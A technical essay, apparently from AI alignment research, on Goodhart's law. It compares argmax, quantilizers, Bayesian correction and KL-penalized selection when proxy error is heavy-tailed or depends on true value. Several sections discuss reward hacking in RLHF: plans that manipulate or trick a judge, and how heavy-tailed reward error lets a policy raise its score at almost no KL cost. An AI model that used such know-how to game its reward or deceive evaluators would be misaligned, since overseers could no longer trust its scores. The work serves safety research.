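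No rule that uses the same scores and beliefs does better than choosing the option with the highest m. The expected true value of a lottery is an average of m over the scores it might pick, and an average can't exceed its largest term. In the example with Cauchy error and projects that are either good or useless, the best quantilizer picks a good project 66.7% of the time. A foundation that picks the project scoring closest to 1.618, where m peaks, gets a good one 72.4% of the time. If it has only three projects, with scores of 1, 4 and 12, their chances of being good are 67%, 63% and 54%, so it should fund the lowest scorer.

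The same holds when one trial in 1,000 is botched and has ten times the usual noise. Among 1,000 projects, argmax on the raw score yields 1.69, the 0.01-quantilizer yields 1.83, and ranking by m yields about 2.19. Ranking by m puts a project that scores 4.6 above one that scores 5.6, because nearly a quarter of the projects scoring 5.6 had botched trials.

Ranking by m also removes the overestimate of the winner's value. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves that selecting a candidate doesn't change its posterior if the true values and the estimates come from the distribution the chooser assumed. Selection uses only the scores, which the posterior already takes into account, so a winner whose corrected value is 2 is worth 2 on average.

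### Skipping the top of the ranking

A simpler remedy is to skip the very top of the ranking, but under Cauchy error the foundation would have to go further down than the top 1%. Funding a random project from between the 90th and 99th percentiles yields a good one 58% of the time, hardly better than the 57% for a random draw from the whole top tenth. Funding the project at the 99th percentile yields a good one 52% of the time. Both rules still choose from well beyond the peak of m, which is at the 75th percentile. Funding the project ranked 250th of 1,000 would raise the chance to 72%.

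A fixed rank can therefore work as well as the full correction, but only if the chooser knows which rank to use, and the best rank depends heavily on the error's tail. If the error follows a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom and V is 0 or 1, m peaks where u² − u = ν. The Cauchy has ν = 1, and the tail gets lighter as ν grows. The table gives the best rank among 1,000 projects and the chance of a good project at three ranks.

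| Error | Best rank | Chance at best rank | Chance at 250th | Chance at 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 250th | 72% | 72% | 52% |
| t, ν = 3 | 97th | 76% | 71% | 68% |
| t, ν = 10 | 7th | 85% | 69% | 85% |
| Gaussian | 1st | 97% | 68% | 93% |

The error distributions with ν = 3 and ν = 10 are hard to tell apart in everyday use. The error exceeds 1 in 19.6% of trials when ν = 3 and in 17.0% when ν = 10. But the best project to fund is the one ranked 97th when ν = 3 and the one ranked 7th when ν = 10. A foundation that funds the 7th project when ν is really 3 gets a good one 66% of the time, instead of the 76% it would get by funding the 97th.

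The chooser could avoid assuming any error distribution by measuring the true value of some past candidates and plotting it against their score percentiles. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that this curve determines the yield of best-of-n at every n. They also prove that the yield can't have more peaks and dips than the curve does. So if the curve has a single peak, the chooser can raise n until one more candidate stops helping.

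They tried a version of this on 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers. They chose a cap on n using half the data and checked it on the other half. Compared with always taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers, the cap raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points on average. On the six combinations where answers scoring in the top eighth were worse than the average answer, the increase was 9.2 points.

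The method can't detect a problem at scores beyond those in the data. Suppose two curves differ only in the top 1 in 100,000 scores. With 1,000 candidates, the yields they imply differ by at most 1% of the range of true value, but with 100,000 candidates they can differ by 63% of it. Gui and colleagues point out that a hidden heavy-tailed part of the error can leave the observed curve unchanged and still bring the yield back to the average at larger n. A curve that rises throughout a pool of 1,000 therefore doesn't justify taking the best of a million.

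### When some scores are noisier than others

A single curve m(u) is enough only if every candidate has the same error distribution. If the chooser knows that some trials are noisier, each noise level has its own curve. In Neyman's programme, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half.

There, ranking by expected value picks an intervention from the quiet group worth 2.29 on average. Raw argmax picks one from the noisy group worth about 1.03, which is less than the expected value of about 70 interventions in the quiet group. Quantilizing the raw scores doesn't help, because the top 1% also come almost entirely from the noisy group, and a random draw from them yields 0.77 on average.

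This correction requires knowing how true value is distributed. When that is unknown, a shortcut is to rank candidates by u − c·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the candidate's noise and c sets the size of the penalty. Bax and colleagues proposed this for choosing advertisements by estimated click rates, some of which are based on far less data than others. With Neyman's two groups, the shortcut works if c is about 3 or more.

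Correcting the proxy doesn't work in general. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studies candidates whose true values come from one unknown distribution and whose scores have Gaussian noise of known size. It proves that raw argmax can be arbitrarily bad. For any distribution of value, there are noise levels at which argmax gets at most four times the average value, while the best rule gets at least half of what it would be possible to get by seeing the true values.

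Their construction makes a few scores very noisy and the rest exact. Take 1,000 projects, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth 1,000 and otherwise worth nothing. If 41 of the scores are extremely noisy, one of those 41 is almost always the highest, and argmax gets at most 4 on average. Ignoring those 41 and taking the project with the highest score among the other 959 gets about 617 on average.

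A penalty large enough to exclude the 41 would solve this case, but it would also reject moderately noisy candidates in favour of a handful of nearly exact ones, even if those are mediocre. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues combine both problems in a construction where no value of c works, even if the chooser sets it after seeing all the scores and noise levels. The best rule in that construction gets a fixed share of the highest true value, while every linear penalty gets only a fixed multiple of the average. This can happen even when true value has a light tail, such as an exponential one.

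They propose a random cut-off on noise instead. The chooser draws a number α uniformly between 0 and 1, keeps the fraction α of candidates with the least noise, and takes the highest scorer among them. In the example with 41 noisy scores, this gets about 340. If a share c of the candidates has small enough noise, the rule is guaranteed at least c²/20 of what someone who could see the true values would get. If half the candidates qualify, that is only 1/80, but the guarantee doesn't shrink as the pool grows. The rule requires only a ranking of the candidates by noise, not the amount of noise in each score.

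The cut-off is random because the chooser doesn't know how much noise is too much. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 is harmless if the best projects are worth 1,000 and ruinous if they are worth 3. If she knew the distribution of value, she could compute each candidate's expected value and wouldn't need a random cut-off.

### Estimating the distribution of value

With many candidates, empirical Bayes methods can estimate the distribution of true value from all the scores and then use it to correct each one. The risk is that the chooser fits the wrong kind of distribution. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* reports simulations in which the analyst assumes too low an average for the true effects, and the usual correction then shrinks large effects too much.

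When some scores are noisier than others, too much shrinkage can also change the ranking. *Compound Selection Decisions* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies a chooser who must select every candidate worth more than its cost. In the paper's simulation, the curve relating average true value to noise level has a sharp bump, but the fitted model assumes a straight line. The table shows the average payoff per candidate, with all costs set to zero.

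| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Select every candidate with a positive score | 0.201 |
| Usual empirical Bayes with the wrong model | 0.228 |
| Same family of cut-offs, tuned for payoff | 0.267 |
| Best possible cut-offs in that family | 0.278 |
| Correct model | 0.295 |

The third rule keeps the wrong model's family of cut-offs but chooses among them by estimating the payoff of each one directly. This is possible because, for Gaussian error of known size, the overstatement among selected candidates depends only on how many scores lie near the cut-off. The average overstatement above a cut-off is Var(X) times the density of scores at the cut-off, divided by the share of candidates above it. In the foundation's example with unit variances, the top 1% begins at a score of 3.29, where the density is 0.0188, so the overstatement is 1.88, the same figure as before. The chooser can subtract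 this from the average score without knowing anything about the distribution of value. (In practice Chen and colleagues have to smooth the cut-off slightly, because no exactly unbiased estimate exists.)

They also tried the method on data from an experiment that sent fictitious job applications to 108 large US firms to detect racial discrimination. The task was to choose which firms to investigate. Simple empirical Bayes did 39% worse than a more flexible model, and tuning the simple model for payoff cut the gap to 25%. When the task was to choose neighbourhoods to recommend to low-income families, tuning helped the simpler models and made little difference to the flexible ones.

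The method still relies on Gaussian error, and it estimates the payoff by averaging over many candidates. Averaging suits an agency that selects hundreds of neighbourhoods. A foundation that funds only the top project has about one score near its cut-off, so it would estimate the overstatement there very poorly.

### A belief about value is another proxy

Replacing u with an estimate of m(u) gives the chooser a new score with its own errors. Suppose the errors in the foundation's scores are Cauchy, and it estimates m by grouping past projects into bands by score and recording the share of good projects in each. The band around 1.6 contains hundreds of projects, about 72% of them good. Ten bands at extreme scores contain three projects each, and about half of all projects with such scores are good. The chance that all three are good in at least one of these bands is 74%, so the band with the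 highest estimate is usually an extreme one that reached 100% by luck. Maximizing the estimate then usually leads the foundation to choose from the top of the original ranking again.

Abram Demski makes the general argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, replying to Stuart Armstrong's proposal to represent uncertainty about the true goal as a probability distribution over possible goals. Demski objects that an average of several slightly wrong goals is itself slightly wrong, so maximizing it hard enough should fail in much the same way. Bayes' rule guarantees good results only if the prior is correct, or at least gives some weight to the truth. Demski thinks either condition is unrealistic for a chooser who is a small part of the world she is modelling.

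A broad prior doesn't remove the problem, because the plan with the highest expected value can still be worth nothing on a measure that has some weight. Suppose the chooser gives 40% to the true measure of value and a combined 60% to two mistaken ones, all on a scale from 0 to 10. A plan worth 5 on all three measures has an expected value of 5. A plan worth 0 on the true measure and 10 on the others has an expected value of 6, so she picks it.

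In the discussion below the essay, Armstrong replies that this assumes true value trades off smoothly against other things. If true value instead collapses whenever some key ingredient is missing, the chooser can build that knowledge into her hypotheses, and plans that lose the ingredient will look bad. Demski adds that hypotheses with substantial weight should agree on much, since they all must fit the same evidence. Armstrong and Demski agree that accounting for more uncertainty reduces the problem, but Demski doubts that doing so eliminates it.

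The foundation's botched trials give some support to both. If the foundation thinks one trial in 10,000 goes wrong when the true rate is one in 1,000, ranking by its mistaken m still yields about 2.15, compared with 2.19 for the correct one. If it ignores botched trials, it takes the top scorer and gets 1.69, less than the 0.01-quantilizer. A rough prior can therefore be good enough, since getting the rate wrong by a factor of ten loses only about 0.04. Leaving out a kind of error altogether loses much more, and more careful arithmetic can't fix that.

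Demski also asks for calibration, meaning that past estimates shouldn't be systematically too high or too low. A foundation that checks its corrected scores against results will eventually notice botched trials. But calibration comes from experience, so it is weakest for the extreme scores that winners often have, because few past scores were that extreme.

### When a lottery is worth having

Noise alone is therefore no reason to randomize, no matter how heavy the error's tail is. Randomizing protects a chooser who suspects that m is wrong in ways she can't specify, because any fixed choice might be the one for which her model is most wrong.

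She can keep the correction and still get this protection. The quantilizer's limit on hidden harm depends only on how much likelier it makes each candidate, so the limit holds for any ranking, including a ranking by m. Under Cauchy error, a 0.1-quantilizer on raw scores finds a good project 57% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer on m draws from the tenth of projects with scores between about 1.3 and 2.0 and finds a good one 72% of the time, less than a percentage point below the rate from maximizing m. Both multiply the expected hidden harm by at most ten. Randomizing loses little here because m is nearly flat around its peak. Under Gaussian error with unit variances, m rises steadily, so the same protection lowers the yield from 2.29 to 1.24.

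Demski finds quantilization appealing because a chooser who is more certain about the true goal can safely use a smaller q. He also thinks some randomness is needed when others can respond to the rule. If applicants learn that the foundation funds whichever project scores closest to 1.618, an applicant with a useless project could arrange a trial that reports exactly that score and win every time. With 1,000 projects and a lottery over the best tenth by m, a single applicant who did this would win one time in a hundred. If a hundred applicants did it, they would fill the whole tenth, and the lottery would always fund one of them.

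## What changes when the error depends on the true value?

The theorems about extreme selection assume that good and bad projects have the same error distribution. If so, light-tailed error is enough to make true value grow without limit. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example where this conclusion fails because the size of the error depends on true value, even though the error is Gaussian with mean zero.

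### Noise that only ordinary projects have

In the example, V is standard Gaussian. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the error is zero, so unusually good or bad projects have exact scores.

A project can score 10 by being worth 10, or by being worth 1 and having an error of 9. Leaving out constants, the density is e^(−50) for the first case and e^(−10.6) for the second. Nearly every project that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary one with a lucky trial. If every project had an error of variance 4, very good projects could have lucky trials too, and true value would keep growing with the score.

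Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0, but it is 1. Among ordinary projects with a high score u, the density of a true value v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)²/8), which is proportional to exp(uv/4 − 5v²/8).

The factor e^(uv/4) gives more weight to higher true values, and increasingly so as the score u grows. At a score of 10, a true value of 1 is 6.5 times as likely as a true value of 0, and at a score of 40 it is about 12,000 times as likely. The average true value therefore approaches the upper edge of the noisy range. Their main point still holds, because true value stops growing even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed. If only projects worth between −0.1 and 0.1 had noisy scores, the limit would be 0.1.

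The table compares the average true value under this error with the value when every project has an error of variance 4.

| Rule | Every project noisy | Only ordinary projects noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 0 |
| Random draw from the top 35% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1.19 | 0.34 |
| Argmax of 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.41 |

Scoring the best projects exactly helps a mild quantilizer but hurts every stricter rule. The average true value m(u) of projects with score u is 0.91 at a score of 1.7, where many projects have a true value of 1.7. It falls to 0.29 at a score of about 4, then climbs slowly towards 1. Argmax would need roughly 10¹⁸ projects to match the best quantilizer.

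### Luck that favours bad projects

If the noisy range runs from −2 to −1 instead, the same calculation gives a limit of −1, which is worse than a random draw. This can't happen with independent error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to find an unbiased score for which extreme selection is worse than random. The solution in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* uses a coin toss to set the error, whose size grows quickly as true value falls.

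In a simple version, the true value V is standard Gaussian, and every project with a positive value gets an exact score. A project with a negative value scores V + V² or V − V² with equal probability, so a project worth −3 scores either 6 or −12. The error averages zero at every true value, and its tail is light because V² has an exponential tail. But a project that scores 6 is almost certainly worth −3, because projects worth 6 are far rarer.

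| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.10 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | −0.68 |
| Argmax of 1,000 | −2.9 |

As the pool grows, the true value argmax yields falls without limit. According to the solution, the trick works for any true value with a finite average and no lower limit. A foundation that checked whether its trials were right on average, separately for good and bad projects, would find nothing wrong with the trials.

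### Proxies that fail in unfamiliar cases

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that independent noise is the wrong model of how proxies usually fail. People choose a proxy because it works well in the cases they know, but in other cases it may be unrelated to true value or even inversely related to it. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world where lifelike models of people far outnumbered actual people. An expert's rating of a research proposal is normally informative, but not if the proposal contains extremely skilful manipulation. The error then depends on the kind of case, and strong selection favours the kind in which the score is too high.

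For example, suppose 999 in every 1,000 of the foundation's projects are of a familiar type, with value and error both standard Gaussian. The other one is of an unfamiliar type, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 and whose true value is the negative of its score.

| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.20 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1.45 |
| Argmax of 1,000 | −1.5 |

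An unfamiliar project has the top score 28% of the time, and it is then worth about −11.5 on average. If the unfamiliar projects' scores were unrelated to their value, argmax would still yield about 1.7, much as it does with botched trials. So a proxy that is uninformative in unfamiliar cases reduces the benefit of selection, but argmax becomes worse than not selecting when the proxy tends to give worse unfamiliar projects higher scores.

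Thomas and Kwa accept that independence fails in practice, but in the discussions of their first post they defended it as a toy model. Some features of a plan both improve it and raise its rating, while others, such as an optimistic tone, only raise its rating. They expect that whatever produces an enormous error, such as tricking the judge into typing a very large number, will usually have little effect on true value. They also said that failures in extreme cases are probably more important overall than the kind they modelled.

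This reply covers the case where an unfamiliar project's score is uninformative, but not Kosoy's other case, where the score and the value are opposed. We can't determine from any assumption about the tails of the error whether plans that fool a judge tend to be harmless or harmful, because that depends on what else the plans do.

### When ambitious plans are also hard to judge

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a dependence between error and true value that can help argmax. It suggests that more complicated plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate, so value and error would both vary more among complicated plans than among simple ones.

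Suppose one project in 1,000 is ambitious, and both its value and its error have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. For either type of project, value makes up half the score on average, so m(u) = u/2 at every score and argmax is the best rule. Among 1,000 projects, it yields about 3.9. Argmax yielded 1.69 in the earlier case, where the one odd project in 1,000 had a noisier trial but the same range of true values as the others.

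This still works if the spread varies so much that value and error are both heavy-tailed, as long as the two always grow in proportion. When asked about this possibility, Thomas and Kwa were not sure that it was natural. They thought that if some feature of a plan makes a judge irrationally approve of it, the plan was probably optimized for approval and would not have an especially large effect on true value. They also mention a different kind of exception, that some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, as formal proofs are. The best candidates then have little error, as in the footnote's example, and the proxy works best where candidates of ordinary value have little error too.

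### Correlated Gaussian errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi study two specific kinds of dependence. In the first, value and error are jointly Gaussian with covariance c. The average true value is still a straight line,

m(u) = u · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

They show that if value varies more than error, Goodhart's law takes the same benign form as with independent Gaussian error. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome when value and error are both light-tailed, but the coin-toss example shows that this doesn't hold for all light-tailed distributions.

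They also find that a negative covariance between true value and error raises the average value of projects above a given cutoff. Better projects then tend to have lower errors, so a project needs a higher true value to reach the cutoff. But a foundation has a fixed number of projects to choose from, not a fixed cutoff, and in that case the effect is usually reversed. In the table, the true value has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5.

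| Covariance | Average value per point of score | Value of the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 3.07 |

With a positive covariance between true value and error, good projects also tend to have errors in their favor, which spreads the scores out and makes the ranking more accurate. The winner is therefore better, even though each score overstates the project's value by more.

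The condition that value varies more than error matters. If the error has variance 4 and its covariance with value is −1.6 (a correlation of −0.8), the slope of m is −1/3. Argmax among 1,000 projects then yields −1.45 and the 0.1-quantilizer −0.78. Any selection for a high score lowers expected true value, and the foundation should fund the lowest scorer. In this case the score is negatively correlated with true value, so testing a modest number of projects at full scale would reveal the problem.

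### Worthless projects with enormous errors

In their second case, value is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and the error tends to be larger for less valuable projects. In one version, the chance that a project worth v has an error above x is exp(−v(x² − 1)), for x of at least 1. A project worth 0.01 has an error above 10 about 37% of the time, while one worth 1 practically never does. Averaged over all projects, the chance of an error above x is 1/x², which is a power law.

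Mild selection works well because moderate scores often belong to valuable projects. The 0.1-quantilizer yields a true value of about 1.8, versus 1 for a random draw. But very high scores require very large errors, which only nearly worthless projects have, so picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 projects yields less than 0.01. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify this as the strong form of Goodhart's law. If the heavy-tailed error were independent of true value, the yield would have returned to the average of 1.

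Majka and El-Mhamdi report that average true value falls faster with rising score when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of the usual lesson about tails. Among projects scoring above 100, the average value is about 0.0001 when the error's tail is 1/x², and about 0.000001 when it is 1/x³. But a score above 100 is also a hundred times rarer in the second case. In both cases the average value of the top fraction q is about q once q is small enough. So a foundation that selects the top 1 in 10,000 does equally badly either way, and the tail affects only how high the scores are. They leave open the dependent cases in which true value is heavy-tailed.

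### When competence is the danger

Marklund and colleagues use a different model, in which the candidates are an AI agent's possible plans, each leading to some outcome. The designer's true preferences give every outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The agent receives a fixed proxy for these preferences, then learns how the world works and maximizes the proxy.

They compare two baselines. One is the value of the best plan chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. The other is the value of optimizing an arbitrary objective with full knowledge of the world. They assume the second is close to zero and far below the first. For example, a robot with random instructions falls over, but an extremely capable robot pursuing a random goal could rearrange the world. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold s between the two baselines.

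Their main theorem states how much information about the designer's wishes the proxy needs if the agent is to stay above that threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · D(s, r).

Here r is the value of optimizing an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and r. Each outcome has some chance of being one that a capable agent could bring about, and p is the highest of these chances. Roughly, D reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes are possible, so the proxy has to cover about 1/p safe ones.

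With s = 0.5, r = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A person who says which of two answers is better gives at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but feasible. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is vastly larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, though these numbers don't come from the theorem.

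The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members have equal rewards, and p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group. The paper's argument that generalizing in this way hardly helps assumes that all the outcomes in a group are possible or impossible together. If each outcome in a group of a million had its own separate one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent could reach the group 63% of the time, and the factor 1/p would drop from a million to 1.6. The difficulty of writing a safe proxy therefore depends mostly on how people's preferences generalize, which the theorem takes as given.

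### Why limited selection can beat both extremes

Under Goldilocks' Law, the other theorem from Marklund and colleagues, some proxy optimized at limited strength beats the uninformed baseline. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent has a million possible plans. Of these, 999,000 lead to ten familiar outcomes, with 99,900 plans leading to each. The familiar outcomes are worth 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The other 1,000 plans each lead to a different strange outcome, worth 0.01 on average. The proxy scores the familiar outcomes correctly but gives the strange ones random scores between 0 and 1.

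| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.50 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.95 |
| 0.0001-quantilizer | 0.48 |
| Argmax | 0.01 |

The random draw makes no use of what the proxy gets right, and argmax picks the strange outcome that happens to score highest. The 0.1-quantilizer nearly always picks a plan with the best familiar outcome, because few plans lead to strange outcomes. Marklund and colleagues limit the agent with a KL penalty instead of a quantilizer, but it can work for the same reason.

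Under independent heavy-tailed error, argmax does only as well as the average plan, worth 0.50 here. In this example it does only as well as the average strange outcome, which is much worse, because it ignores how many plans lead to each outcome. It still doesn't reach the worst possible outcome, which would require an agent to pursue the opposite of the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues say that this could be far worse than the catastrophes they have in mind.

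They note that a designer can usually correct the proxy once she has identified a failure, but that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They therefore suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, using the designer's reactions and the agent's questions about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems cover only agents that maximize a fixed proxy. They leave open whether a system trained on a proxy and then deployed without further learning behaves like such an agent.

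### Which candidates have the large errors

When the error depends on the true value, whether argmax yields more true value than quantilization depends on which candidates have the largest upward errors and how common those candidates are. The shape of the error's tail no longer decides it.

| Dependence | Extremely strong selection yields | Best of argmax, quantilizer and random draw |
|---|---|---|
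| Value and error vary more together | Ever more value | Argmax |
| Only ordinary candidates have noisy scores | The best of the ordinary candidates | Mild quantilizer, in any realistic pool |
| Rare bad candidates have very high scores | Worse than average, sometimes without limit | Quantilizer |
| Score and value are opposed throughout | Ever less value | Random draw |

Weaker selection solves the problem only in the middle two rows. In the third row, the quantilizer works because bad candidates with high scores are rare in the base distribution. In the last row, scores are misleading throughout the base distribution, so a quantilizer only does less damage than argmax. A chooser can detect the last row's problem by testing ordinary candidates, but the third row's rare bad candidates may not appear in a test until selection is strong enough to pick them.

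## Does a KL penalty protect against heavy-tailed error?

A quantilizer limits how much likelier any one candidate can become. Developers of language models mostly use a different limit, a penalty on the KL divergence from the base distribution. If P₀ is the base distribution and P is the distribution of a rule's picks, then

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/P₀(x)).

The ratio P(x)/P₀(x) is the factor by which the rule makes candidate x more likely, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the rule's picks. A 0.01-quantilizer makes every candidate in the top 1% 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Because the KL divergence averages a logarithm, even an enormous factor adds little to it if the rule rarely picks those candidates. When error is heavy-tailed, these rare picks can have errors large enough to raise the average proxy score substantially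 while the KL divergence stays small.

### The penalized objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer. They then train a language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If this second stage goes too far, the model writes nonsense that happens to score well. According to the reference book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 guard against this with a KL penalty. The trained model should then maximize

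E_P[U] − β · KL(P ‖ P₀),

where a smaller β means stronger selection.

This objective has an exact solution. Let Z be the average of exp(U/β) over the base distribution, and let P* be the distribution that multiplies each candidate's base probability by exp(U/β) and divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(x) = β log(P*(x)/P₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

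E_P[U] − β · KL(P ‖ P₀) = β log Z − β · KL(P ‖ P*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best choice is P = P*. Suppose the possible replies score 0, 1 and 2, with base probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Their optimal probabilities are 74%, 20% and 6% with β = 1, and 2.5%, 14% and 84% with β = 0.25.

Physicists call P* the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same result through control theory and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explicitly assumes that Z is finite, a condition that is easy to overlook.

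### What happens to true value

Since U = V + X, the factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If value and error are independent in the base distribution, they stay independent after reweighting, each by its own factor. True value then has the distribution it would have if the chooser could see V and selected on it with the same β. The error therefore doesn't affect the true value obtained at a given β, but raising the error adds to the KL divergence.

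For a Gaussian V, the factor exp(V/β) raises the mean by Var(V)/β and adds Var(V)/(2β²) nats of KL divergence. The same holds for a Gaussian error. If both variances are 1, the rule raises the mean true value by 1/β and adds 1/β² nats in total, half of which comes from raising the error.

A weaker penalty never lowers true value under independent error, as long as Z is finite. This holds even where the conditional mean curve m(u) falls, because the factor exp(V/β) favours better candidates whatever the error's shape. But the gain can be tiny for the amount of KL divergence used. In the foundation's example, one trial in 1,000 is botched, with an error of standard deviation 10. At 4.6 nats, the reweighted rule takes 38% of its picks from botched trials and gets an average true value of 0.36. The 0.01-quantilizer gets 1.83 with the same KL divergence. The quantilizer treats a score of 40 like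 any other score in the top 1%, while exponential reweighting makes it about a million times more likely. The reweighted rule would need about 176 nats to reach 1.83.

Kwa and colleagues state in their Theorem 4 that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper bound, the optimum's true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. The optimum raises the probability of a candidate worth 11, relative to one worth 10, by a factor of e^(1/β), which also grows without limit. But their definition of light tails includes exponential tails, for which the theorem fails.

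Suppose the error follows a Laplace distribution with scale b. Then Z, the average of exp(X/β), is infinite for any β of b or less, and for β below b the objective has no maximum. As β falls towards b, the true value of a Gaussian V rises only to Var(V)/b, the same limit it approaches as a cutoff gets stricter. With both variances equal to 1, this limit is 1.41, and the true value at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats is 1.20. Theorem 4 is correct if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as Gaussian tails do, because Z is then finite for every β.

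### Comparing the rules at equal KL

KL divergence also gives a common scale for comparing the selection rules. For best-of-n, researchers often use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues proved is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely replies, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same reply twice. By this formula, best-of-270 has about the same KL divergence as a 0.01-quantilizer.

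The table compares the rules at 4.6 nats, with Gaussian value and error of variance 1.

| Rule | Average true value | Largest factor by which a candidate becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential reweighting (β = 0.47) | 2.15 | No limit |
| Best of about 270 | 2.01 | 270 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1.88 | 100 |

With Gaussian error, exponential reweighting must yield the most true value of any rule with the same KL divergence, because it has the highest average score and each extra point of score is worth half a point of true value. Its advantage over the quantilizer comes from the extra weight it puts on the highest scores. It makes a candidate scoring 5 about 460 times likelier and one scoring 6 about 3,900 times likelier, while the quantilizer makes both 100 times likelier. With the botched trials included, the quantilizer yields more true value, because those trials account for nearly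 all of the highest scores.

Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n beat KL-regularized reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. This doesn't contradict the table, because training may stop short of the optimum and many of these comparisons use the win rate (how often a reply beats one from the base model) instead of the average score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) avoids training by reweighting pools of 8,192 sampled replies. Its stand-in for true value followed the same growth law under exponential reweighting as under best-of-n.

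### How a heavy tail defeats the penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if the base distribution of scores is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. To construct one, they choose a high threshold t, raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and slightly lower the probability of everything else to compensate. Giving scores above t a probability of c/t adds at least about c to the average.

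Suppose the chance that a score exceeds u is 1/u³, and take c = 10 and t = 10,000. In the base distribution, one candidate in a trillion scores above 10,000. In the new distribution, one draw in 1,000 does, and the rest behave like draws from the base distribution. Each candidate above 10,000 is therefore a billion times more likely than before. Since log(10⁹) is 20.7, these candidates add 0.001 × 20.7, or about 0.021 nats, to the KL divergence. The slightly lower probability of all other candidates subtracts 0.001, for a total of about 0.02 nats. Candidates above 10,000 score 15,000 on average, so the average score rises by about 15.

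With heavy tails, the KL divergence stays small because the logarithm of the base probability grows in magnitude more slowly than t, and it is multiplied by a probability of c/t. With lighter tails, the logarithm grows at least as fast as t, which cancels the fall in c/t. The table gives the KL divergence of the same construction with c = 10 for three types of tail.

| Threshold t | Power law (1/u³) | Exponential | Gaussian |
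|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

Under the exponential tail, a gain of about 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at every high threshold. Under the Gaussian tail, the required divergence grows with the threshold. More generally, by Theorem 2, if a light-tailed quantity has a limited KL divergence from its base distribution, its average is also limited and approaches the base average as the divergence goes to zero.

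This also limits how much such a rule can raise true value. If V is Gaussian with variance 1, a rule with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise V's average by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, even if it selects on V directly. Here the divergence comes from selecting on error, so under independence true value hardly changes, while the proxy gains 15.

Theorem 3 extends this to language models, which write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of every reply scoring above t by the same factor, then work out the token probabilities that would produce this distribution. The KL divergence of the whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, so spreading the change over many tokens doesn't increase the total.

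With heavy-tailed error, the penalized objective has no maximum at any β. If the probability of scoring above t is raised from c/t to t^(−0.8), then as t increases, the average score grows without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero. At t = 10¹⁰, the average score has risen by 150 and the KL divergence is about 0.0000005 nats. The formula for the optimum also fails, because exp(u/β) grows faster than any power law falls, which makes Z infinite.

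### Scores with a ceiling

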